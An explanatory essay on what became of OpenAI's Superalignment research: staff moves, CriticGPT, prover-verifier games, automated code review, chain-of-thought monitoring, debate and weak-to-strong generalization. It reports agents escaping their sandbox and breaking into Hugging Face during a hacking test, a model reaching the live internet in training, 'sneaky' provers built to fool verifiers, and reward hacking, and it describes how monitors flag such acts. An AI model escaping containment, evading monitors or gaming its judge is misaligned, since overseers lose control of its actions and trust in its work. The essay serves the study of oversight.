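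Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. He wrote that he was excited "to continue the superalignment mission" there, with a new team that would work on the three subjects at the core of Superalignment's programme. Lazzaro (2024) observed in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that the job sounded almost identical to his old one. His choice of the same three subjects suggests that he left because of the conditions at OpenAI rather than because he had lost faith in the research.

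In June 2024 Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that said it would build a safe superintelligence and release no other product first. This would spare its researchers the competition with product teams that Leike had complained about. But Sutskever was now trying to build the kind of system that Superalignment had been preparing to control, so his move is weaker evidence than Leike's that the team's research continued elsewhere.

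The table lists the destinations of the people whose moves are easiest to document. It includes Schulman, who was never on the Superalignment team but inherited its work.

| Person or group | Connection with the work | What happened at OpenAI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leader | Resigned in May 2024 | Joined Anthropic to lead a team on the same problems |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-leader | Resigned in May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
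| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Member | OpenAI reportedly fired him in spring 2024 | Founded an investment firm |
| William Saunders | Member | Left in early 2024 | Testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI safety |
| Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Authors of the weak-to-strong paper | Left by August 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Bowen Baker and Leo Gao | Authors of the weak-to-strong paper | Stayed | Published from OpenAI in March 2025 on monitoring models' reasoning |
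| John Schulman | Took over the work in May 2024 | Left in August 2024 | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 |
| The remaining members, about 25 in May 2024 | Staff | OpenAI told them it was reassigning them | No public list of their new teams |

The table probably exaggerates the proportion of people who left, because departures attract reporters, while someone who stayed and moved to a product team would leave almost no public trace. Researchers who publish are also easier to follow than engineers who don't, so the people named are not a representative sample. The table does show that some researchers who wrote the weak-to-strong paper went to Anthropic and others remained at OpenAI, so both companies had people who knew the research first-hand.

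Schulman led the work for less than three months. In early August 2024 he announced on X that he was joining Anthropic because he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research.

Schulman's account is hard to reconcile with Leike's. OpenAI may have become more generous after the criticism in May, or Schulman may have had easier access to compute because he already ran an important team. He may also have been polite because he was leaving a company he had helped to found. OpenAI had now lost three leaders of its alignment research in three months, two of them to the same competitor.

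In the same post, Schulman wrote that the alignment team was coming together around some promising projects and was in capable hands under his successors, Mia Glaese, Boaz Barak and others. Glaese had come to OpenAI from DeepMind, and Barak was a computer scientist at Harvard. So by August 2024 OpenAI once again had an alignment team with named leaders, although it reorganized its safety work again in 2026. Unlike Superalignment, the new team had no public deadline and no announced share of the company's compute.

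## Scalable oversight after Superalignment

In mid-2024, within weeks of closing Superalignment, OpenAI published two of the team's papers on scalable oversight. The team had done most of this work before it closed, so the papers are better evidence of what it had been doing than of what OpenAI did next. In one, a model pointed out flaws in code to a human judge. In the other, a strong model learned to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Researchers elsewhere were mostly testing a third method, debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge.

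Leike had not expected such methods to be enough by themselves. In a comment on OpenAI's launch announcement, he guessed that scalable oversight would contribute a lot to aligning a roughly human-level research system, because it could provide very precise feedback in training. But he saw no good reason to believe that debate and similar methods would keep working indefinitely as models improved.

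### A critic for computer code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, to review ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT receives a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer. In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a certain folder. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name, and CriticGPT's comment points out that a file in a folder with a similar name would also pass. The method relies on flaws like this being easier to confirm than to find, so that a programmer who would never have thought of the flaw can still see that it is real.

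To train a critic, researchers need to know which criticisms are right, and nobody has a full list of the bugs in ordinary code. So the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The team also asked them to check that an existing critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that people rate critiques instead of answers.

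Contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training wrote their own reviews for comparison. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each review. Raters who didn't know which reviews came from a model preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made by itself. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs. The researchers estimated that getting the same improvement in bug detection from a bigger model alone would take about 30 times as much computing power in initial training.

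CriticGPT also worked to some extent outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", and asked people to recheck the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two groups are not quite comparable because the first contains only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, although flagging suspect answers is part of its purpose.

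The critic's main weakness was that it reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so the team wrote a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and selected one by its predicted quality plus a bonus for each comment. Raising the bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

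People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did alone. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. That division of labour is reasonable as long as CriticGPT's comments cover the serious problems. If they leave one out, a person who mostly deletes comments may not notice.

McAleese and colleagues tested short pieces of code, and they acknowledged that real bugs can span many lines and be hard to explain. The purpose of better reviews was to produce a better-behaved model, but they did not test whether this happens because training two models for the comparison would have cost too much.

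### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make a model's answers easier to follow, rather than giving the judge a critic to help assess them. They had noticed that a model rewarded only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these more slowly and less accurately than the model's earlier ones.

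The researchers' remedy was a game between a small model, the verifier, and a much larger one, the prover. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions, using correct and incorrect examples for which the researchers know the answer.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
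3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, so the next verifier can learn from the tricks that fooled the last one.

The reward that worked best depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions in its batch:

- If V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′.
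- If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

Suppose a wrong solution scores half a point above average. The prover gains 0.5 in the sneaky role and loses 0.5 in the helpful role. It loses a full point for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing, even in the helpful role, which pushes it to make correct work easy to check.

Kirchner and colleagues defined the ideal result by two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could produce. Neural networks can only approximate these conditions.

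Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier. By the end, hurried contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the model's original ones, although the prover solved many more problems. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The paper calls this loss a "legibility tax" and suggests that a second model that rewrote finished solutions for readers might reduce it.

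The researchers had trained the prover only against a small model and were surprised that its solutions also became easier for the contractors to check. This matters because the small model was a substitute for people. The evidence is weaker on whether people also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch as training went on, because it comes from a pilot study the researchers considered flawed.

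The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and gave poor legibility when the two were equal. The authors could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. But if the lower limit is real, a supervisor can be too weak for this method to help.

A more basic difficulty is that the researchers had the correct answer to every training problem, whereas Superalignment was preparing for problems without known answers. For those, the method would depend on the prover still writing checkable solutions when the problems were unfamiliar. The researchers couldn't test this because they used only one set of school mathematics problems.

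Besides Leike, two of the paper's authors, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, had left OpenAI by the time it appeared. Maja Trębacz, a lead author on the CriticGPT paper, stayed.

### Automated code review at OpenAI

In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog, that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but had not been suitable for practical use. Their new reviewer works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer can read a whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw one short answer at a time. By October 2025, the new reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

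The team wanted the reviewer to raise an issue only when the expected benefit was greater than the cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed bug would take up 60 minutes of a programmer's time later, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 70% chance of being right saves an average of 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes. One with a 20% chance loses an average of 14 minutes (12 − 10 − 16 = −14), so the reviewer should leave it out.

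The team therefore chose to let the tool miss some real bugs so that programmers would trust it and keep using it. When it trains models to write code, the team instead lets the automatic checker be oversensitive. Missing some bugs makes sense for a product, but some of the flaws that matter most in a very capable model's work may be ones that the reviewer suspects but isn't sure about.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These response rates are better evidence that the comments were useful than that they were correct, since a busy programmer may ignore a good comment or accept a poor one.

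The team also tested whether checking code takes less computation than writing it. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had confirmed, even with a small fraction of the computation Codex had used to write the code. This supports the idea behind scalable oversight that checking can be easier than doing. However, as the researchers reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. The test also included only bugs that people could recognize, so it couldn't show how well the reviewer would catch bugs that people can't recognize.

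The reviewer and the code writer are versions of the same underlying model, so the team watched for signs that the model was learning to get around its own checks. The team found the reviewer similarly effective on human and machine code, but had no good way to measure the risk of evasion directly. It also worried that programmers would treat a review that found no problems as a guarantee.

Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, presented all this as scalable oversight in practice and said that OpenAI used the reviewer on every internal code change. One of CriticGPT's authors was still developing the idea at OpenAI, with named colleagues and a working product, so the company had clearly reassigned the problem for code. Code is easier to check than a legal opinion or a research plan, though, because a reviewer can run a program to see whether it works.

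### The growth of monitoring

OpenAI has put much more effort into watching how its models behave. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to detect misbehaviour. It became practical with models that reason at length. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that its researchers saw the first results that made them confident they could train such models at scale in mid-2023, about when the company launched Superalignment. The team's founders could hardly have built their plan around this kind of monitoring.

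The March 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had stayed on after Superalignment, was about this kind of monitoring. In 2026 OpenAI made monitoring a condition of much of its training. That July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, says the company was strengthening its safeguards because of the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

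Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new rules required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as one called Sol could use tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. This increase is separate from the 20% compute pledge, although OpenAI could presumably count the spending towards the pledge under Jason Kwon's broad reading of it.

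By late October, automated tools scanned the models' internal activity for warning signs, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. AI reviewers checked the models' reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Other AI systems investigated suspicious cases and could alert people.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the activity recorded in the Hugging Face incident. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their enclosure, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but the test was favourable because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident. A real case in September is better evidence. A model reached the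 live internet during training, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI has also given monitoring a prominent place in its stated approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company admitted that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, listed monitoring alongside alignment, sandboxes (isolated environments for running models) and safeguards that block harmful activity. It described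 close monitoring of behaviour mainly as protection while a model is in use inside the company.

### Misconduct and mistakes

Monitoring does part of what scalable oversight was supposed to do. Thousands of agents write more than any staff could read, so OpenAI uses AI systems to read it and bring a few cases to people's attention. If a model deliberately presents wrong work as right, its reasoning may show this. Detecting such deception is a large part of the problem for anyone whose main fear is a deceptive model.

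A model can be honest and still be wrong. Suppose a company asks a model to design a storage tank for a chemical, and the model misjudges how quickly the chemical corrodes steel. A monitor would find no plot in the model's reasoning and no broken rule, so someone would still have to discover that the tank will leak. Kirchner and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024 between explaining how a model reached its answer and making the answer easy to verify, and noted that a system can have either property without the other.

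Training for candid reasoning can also conflict with training for checkable answers. Prover-verifier training deliberately shapes a model's written reasoning, and its inventors warned that this pressure could make the model more likely to hide its intentions. They suggested leaving the reasoning alone and having a separate model turn it into a readable proof. A company that wants both might have to train for them separately.

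So monitoring addresses a narrower problem than the one Superalignment took on, though an urgent one in 2026. OpenAI's publications that autumn leaned towards the narrower problem. The company's safety page listed nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, on subjects such as detecting misalignment, stopping AI workloads and protecting teenagers. None of the titles referred to helping people judge work beyond their own abilities. In late November, OpenAI's alignment blog, where the code review post had appeared, featured a method for evaluating the safety of conversations. These posts suggest what the company was focusing on, but they are weak evidence that the broader work had stopped, since a long research project would not show up in a month of headlines.

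On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI's models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, and that the first limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they also warned that a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. OpenAI had given much the same reason for founding Superalignment three years earlier.

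Outsiders may soon be able to say more about how well the monitors work. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organizations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

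### Scalable oversight outside OpenAI

Work on scalable oversight continues at Anthropic, where Leike now co-leads the Alignment Science team, which includes it among its subjects. Kirchner also joined Anthropic, which had been working on the problem long before they arrived.

Anthropic's research had already addressed how to test a method for judging work that nobody can judge. juan v, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, explains that a direct test is impossible because the experimenters wouldn't know whether the method had given the right result. Researchers instead use sandwiching, in which they choose questions that experts can answer and give them to people who can't answer them reliably, along with a model that is also unreliable. The researchers withhold the experts' answers until the end, then use them to check whether the people and the model together answered correctly.

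In November 2022 Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants used a language model to help them answer questions from two standard tests, one of academic and professional knowledge and one of reading comprehension. Participants working with the model were more accurate than either the participants or the model alone. Anthropic took this as a sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models. Leike was still at OpenAI then, and Superalignment did not yet exist.

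Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, an even older method, in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two models defend different answers to a question, and a judge who couldn't answer it alone picks the winner. Training rewards the models for winning. The tenant with the Japanese lease could listen to one translator who says her deposit is refundable and another who says it isn't, each pointing to the words that support their reading. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when a capable opponent is looking for its weak point. A lone critic has no opponent to challenge its false alarms.

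The early experiments, which Kirchner and colleagues summarized, gave mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not improve the accuracy of judges with limited time. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. That same year, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic reported that training made debating models more convincing and their judges more accurate. In 2024 Khan and colleagues trained models only to be persuasive, without telling them the right answers, and these debaters still helped both human and model judges.

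These experiments mostly used questions about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not, so a debater could prove a point by quoting the story. Superalignment was worried about situations where the judge could have the whole document and still not understand it, so a quotation would help much less. A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long that its opponent couldn't find the error. Alignment researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Leike was puzzled that it had changed so many people's minds about debate, since he had never expected the method to work without limit.

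The people who proposed debate had left OpenAI well before Superalignment closed. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Irving went to DeepMind and later to the UK AI Security Institute. In 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate a model's work and people use similar help to train the assistants. McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of that method. Superalignment inherited much of its programme from these earlier projects, so closing it could not have ended the research even if nobody had left for a competitor.

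Smaller groups also work on the subject. juan v's project began in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 debate study, was the mentor, and a charitable fund paid for the project. Grants from the UK institute's Alignment Project also help sustain alignment research, but they don't show that Superalignment's own work moved to the recipients.

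OpenAI's descendant of CriticGPT was in wide use by autumn 2025. So when Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that researchers had largely discussed scalable oversight in theoretical terms, this was already out of date for software.

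## Weak-to-strong generalization after Superalignment

Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor, while research on weak-to-strong generalization studies how well a strong model can do when its supervisor stays weak. Leike had hoped to avoid relying on models to generalize to new kinds of work. He told Filan that he had wanted people to check a sample of every kind of task, so that the unchecked work would resemble the checked work. Neural networks often generalize badly to unfamiliar tasks, and researchers understood little about why. But Sutskever kept raising the question of generalization, and by mid-2023 Collin Burns, who had come to OpenAI from a doctorate at Berkeley, was leading a new effort on it. Leike also thought it could serve as a check on scalable oversight, because researchers could train one model with each approach and compare the models' answers.

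### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had no superhuman model to supervise, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) they used a small model in place of human supervisors and a much larger model in place of the superhuman one.

They hoped that the large model already had most of the abilities it needed. Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable but often misses sarcasm. A large model trained on its labels can recognize sarcasm, but some of those labels describe scathing reviews as favourable. The large model could learn to classify reviews well despite the bad labels, or it could learn to imitate the small model, including its mistakes about sarcasm.

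The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy, the weak score.
2. The small model labels a new set of examples.
3. They train the large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measure the weak-to-strong score.
4. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from the three scores. If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model scores 78% after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is (78 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.6, or 60%.

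A model with a respectable PGR can still make many mistakes. In this example, the large model gets 22 answers in 100 wrong, compared with 10 if it had been trained on correct labels. Researchers also need correct labels to calculate a PGR, so they can't use it to measure success on a problem that nobody can solve.

### What worked and what did not

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling. The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move, and in reward modelling it had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

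| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
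| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The strong models outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, even though the researchers had trained them only to reproduce the supervisors' labels. Larger models recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess.

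The confidence loss addresses the problem of the sarcastic review. Ordinary training penalizes the large model whenever it disagrees with the small one. The confidence loss is an added term that rewards the large model for confidence in its own prediction, even when the small model's label contradicts it. If the large model is fairly sure that a review is scathing, the added term pushes it towards "unfavourable" while the wrong label pushes it the other way.

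The confidence loss helps only if the student's own judgement is better than its supervisor's. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that it made results slightly worse for smaller students and did not work on ChatGPT preferences. Where it worked best, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Reward modelling, the task most relevant to Superalignment, gave the poorest results. A reward model turns people's ratings into a training signal for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the team expected to fail on superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly without further work. They described their own techniques as proofs of concept rather than something a company should use.

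### Two reasons for caution

The researchers gave two reasons why the experiment might be easier than the real problem.

Superhuman models may be much better at imitating their human supervisors than the students in the experiment were at imitating theirs. A model trained on billions of pages of human writing will be good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. A large language model has had much less training in predicting the mistakes of a smaller one. Larger students in the experiment copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but that may be because those errors were unfamiliar. A model trained by people might more easily learn to tell them what they expect to hear.

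Even in the experiment, the student showed signs of imitating its supervisor. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the training data ended, because the student was learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

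The other concern is that people had already written about many of the tasks. The text GPT-4 was pretrained on almost certainly includes simple science questions like those in one of the datasets, so the weak labels may have brought out knowledge it had gained in pretraining. Nobody will have written down the answers to problems beyond human ability, so a superhuman model's knowledge of them may be harder to bring out.

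Burns and colleagues made a small attempt to address this concern by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from unlabeled images. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet. This shows that the effect doesn't require a student to have seen the labels before, though classifying images is very different from judging alignment research.

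### OpenAI and the authors after May 2024

OpenAI does not appear to have published new research on weak-to-strong generalization since it closed Superalignment. Superalignment's paper on the subject appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024, but the work dates from 2023. Neither of the two posts featured on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* in late November 2026 was about weak-to-strong generalization.

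OpenAI also does not seem to have named a team or person responsible for weak-to-strong generalization. It may have a job advertisement or an internal project that has gone unnoticed, but judging by the public evidence, it has dropped the problem.

At least five of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by August 2024, including Burns, Leike and Kirchner, who all joined Anthropic. Baker and Gao were still at OpenAI in March 2025. This count excludes the other five authors, so more may have left.

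Burns has since left Anthropic too. In spring 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then replaced him with Chris Fall before he had finished joining, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

Leike said his team at Anthropic would work on the problem. The clearest evidence that it has is a 2025 paper he and Burns co-authored on training a model without human labels. Anthropic also used the problem in its 2026 study of AI agents as alignment researchers.

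Much of the other research has happened outside the large laboratories. OpenAI had released code for the experiment, and anyone with two models of different sizes can run a version of it. Mathematicians can also study the problem without a language model.

### Theories of when it happens

Theorists wanted to explain why a student trained to copy its teacher should end up better than the teacher. One answer is that the student cannot copy all of the teacher's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues connected the improvement to "misfit" in 2024, meaning the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the relationship as:

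student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Here ε is a small correction. In a made-up example where the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20.

Each possible way of labelling the data can be pictured as a point on a map, with a fence around those the student can learn. The correct labelling is inside the fence and the teacher's is outside. A student trained to match the teacher will stop at the point on the fence nearest to the teacher's labelling. If the fence has no inward bends, that point is closer to the correct labelling than the teacher's labelling is.

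The result depends on more than the size of the misfit, because a student that disagreed with its teacher at random would have a large misfit without being any more accurate. The earlier proofs typically assumed that the student could learn the correct labelling, and they didn't explain why the student usually had to be larger than its teacher. The 2025 paper needs neither that assumption nor the well-shaped fence.

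Other theories look for the cause in the way researchers train the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups:

- The student can represent patterns that the teacher cannot.
- Its training includes stronger or different regularization, which discourages it from fitting every detail of the labels.
- Training stops before it has absorbed all of the teacher's errors.

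The paper then sets these differences aside and studies a teacher and student of the same kind. The student is trained to completion on new examples that the teacher has labelled, and the number of those examples is treated as a separate possible cause. When the student is larger than the teacher, both the number of examples and the student's size matter.

These explanations can all be right in different circumstances. Each suggests something an engineer could adjust, such as the amount of data or when to stop training. But many of the proofs concern linear regression or very simple networks, because researchers can analyse those exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) is an attempt to extend the analysis to networks that learn their own features from the data.

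Some theoretical results also show limits to the effect. Wu and Sahai (2025) showed that, in one simplified setting, a student could shift from generalizing well to guessing at random as conditions changed. However, *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proved that weak feedback can improve a strong model by drawing out knowledge it already has, which is close to what Burns and colleagues had suspected. The proof does not establish whether a particular model has that knowledge.

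### Bad labels and the remaining gap

Two years of further work did not make the method dependable. As a baseline for its study of AI agents, Anthropic had two researchers spend seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods. Using a pair of small open models, they recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). OpenAI had recovered 80% on its language tasks, but with different models and tasks, so the difference doesn't mean that the field went backwards.

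A weak supervisor can pass its biases on to a strong student. Suppose most of the scans of sick patients in a dataset come from one hospital, whose machine prints a small mark in the corner. A weak model may learn to look for the mark, and its labels may teach the student to do the same. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses when the student overcomes such a bias. It proposes retraining the student on the examples about which it is most confident, and reports substantial gains over the ordinary method.

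*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that a weak supervisor's confident errors can ruin the student's training if the new examples differ from those the supervisor learned from. The paper's method uses the supervisor's internal activity to estimate when its labels are reliable, and gives the student only some of them. This seems a sensible way to use a supervisor whose labels vary in reliability, although the experimenters still need a way to learn what distinguishes a reliable label.

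Training a strong model directly on a weaker model's behaviour can also damage abilities the strong model already has. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes comparing two weaker models, one better at the task than the other, and applying the difference between them to the strong model. The strong model then learns the direction of the improvement without dropping to the weaker models' level.

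Even the choice of supervisor remains open. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026) argues for choosing a supervisor by what its student inherits rather than by its accuracy. A supervisor that makes a few systematic mistakes could well be worse for the student than one that makes more mistakes, but at random.

### Debate with a weak judge

Debate can give the student better labels to begin with. Two months after OpenAI's paper, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) described one way to combine debate with weak-to-strong generalization. Given a science question and a proposed answer, one model argues that the answer is right and another that it is wrong. After several rounds, the weak supervisor reads their final explanations and labels the answer. The strong student then trains on these labels.

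The experiment used questions from SciQ, which Burns and colleagues had given as an example of material probably present in GPT-4's pretraining data. Good results on it would therefore be weak evidence of good results on questions whose answers nobody has published.

More recent work uses the weak judge directly in reinforcement learning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate has an advantage in this setting. The researchers built on code by Samuel Arnesen from a debate project at New York University. They received funding from Coefficient Giving and computing credits from Thinking Machines, the company John Schulman joined in 2025.

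*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested how many turns a debate needs by comparing an answer alone, an answer followed by a criticism, and an answer followed by a criticism and a reply. In reward hacking, a model learns to please its judge without giving better answers. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone.

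With the weakened judge, each extra turn of debate kept the judge's decisions more reliable during training and made the trained model's answers more accurate. With the normal judge, the reply added nothing in preliminary tests because the judge was already reliable enough without it. This pattern is encouraging, since debate is meant to help people judge work beyond their own abilities. However, when both judges saw an answer and a criticism, the weakened one was still much less reliable, so debate made up for only part of its weakness.

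### Training without human labels

If human labels are poor, researchers could also try working without them. Burns had worked on this before he joined OpenAI. In 2022 he and three colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches inside a model for a pattern that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. In February 2024 he was still interested in making models honest without labels, according to his biography for the talk OpenAI's *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024).

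He continued this work at Anthropic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns and Leike, trained models on labels the models had generated themselves (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025). They called this a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which researchers ignore the weak supervision.

Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set a score:

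score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. For example, a model that has labelled "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true can easily predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests" is also true. The penalty for contradictions prevents the trivial solution of labelling every statement true, which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

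The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any contradictions this creates, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. Bad starting labels did only moderate harm, since the search could correct them later.

| Task | ICM, no human labels | CCS, no human labels | Training on provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
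| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | 79.7% | Not reported | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The researchers wrote that they were very sceptical at first because the results seemed too good to be true. They repeated the experiment after removing the correct labels from the data file, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with another model and different code.

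The blogging task is the most relevant to superhuman models. People guessed correctly only about 60% of the time, so their labels would have been a poor guide, and the model did almost as well without labels as with correct ones. But the model may have been able to find the answers easily in what it had learned from ordinary text, and the task is far simpler than judging a research programme.

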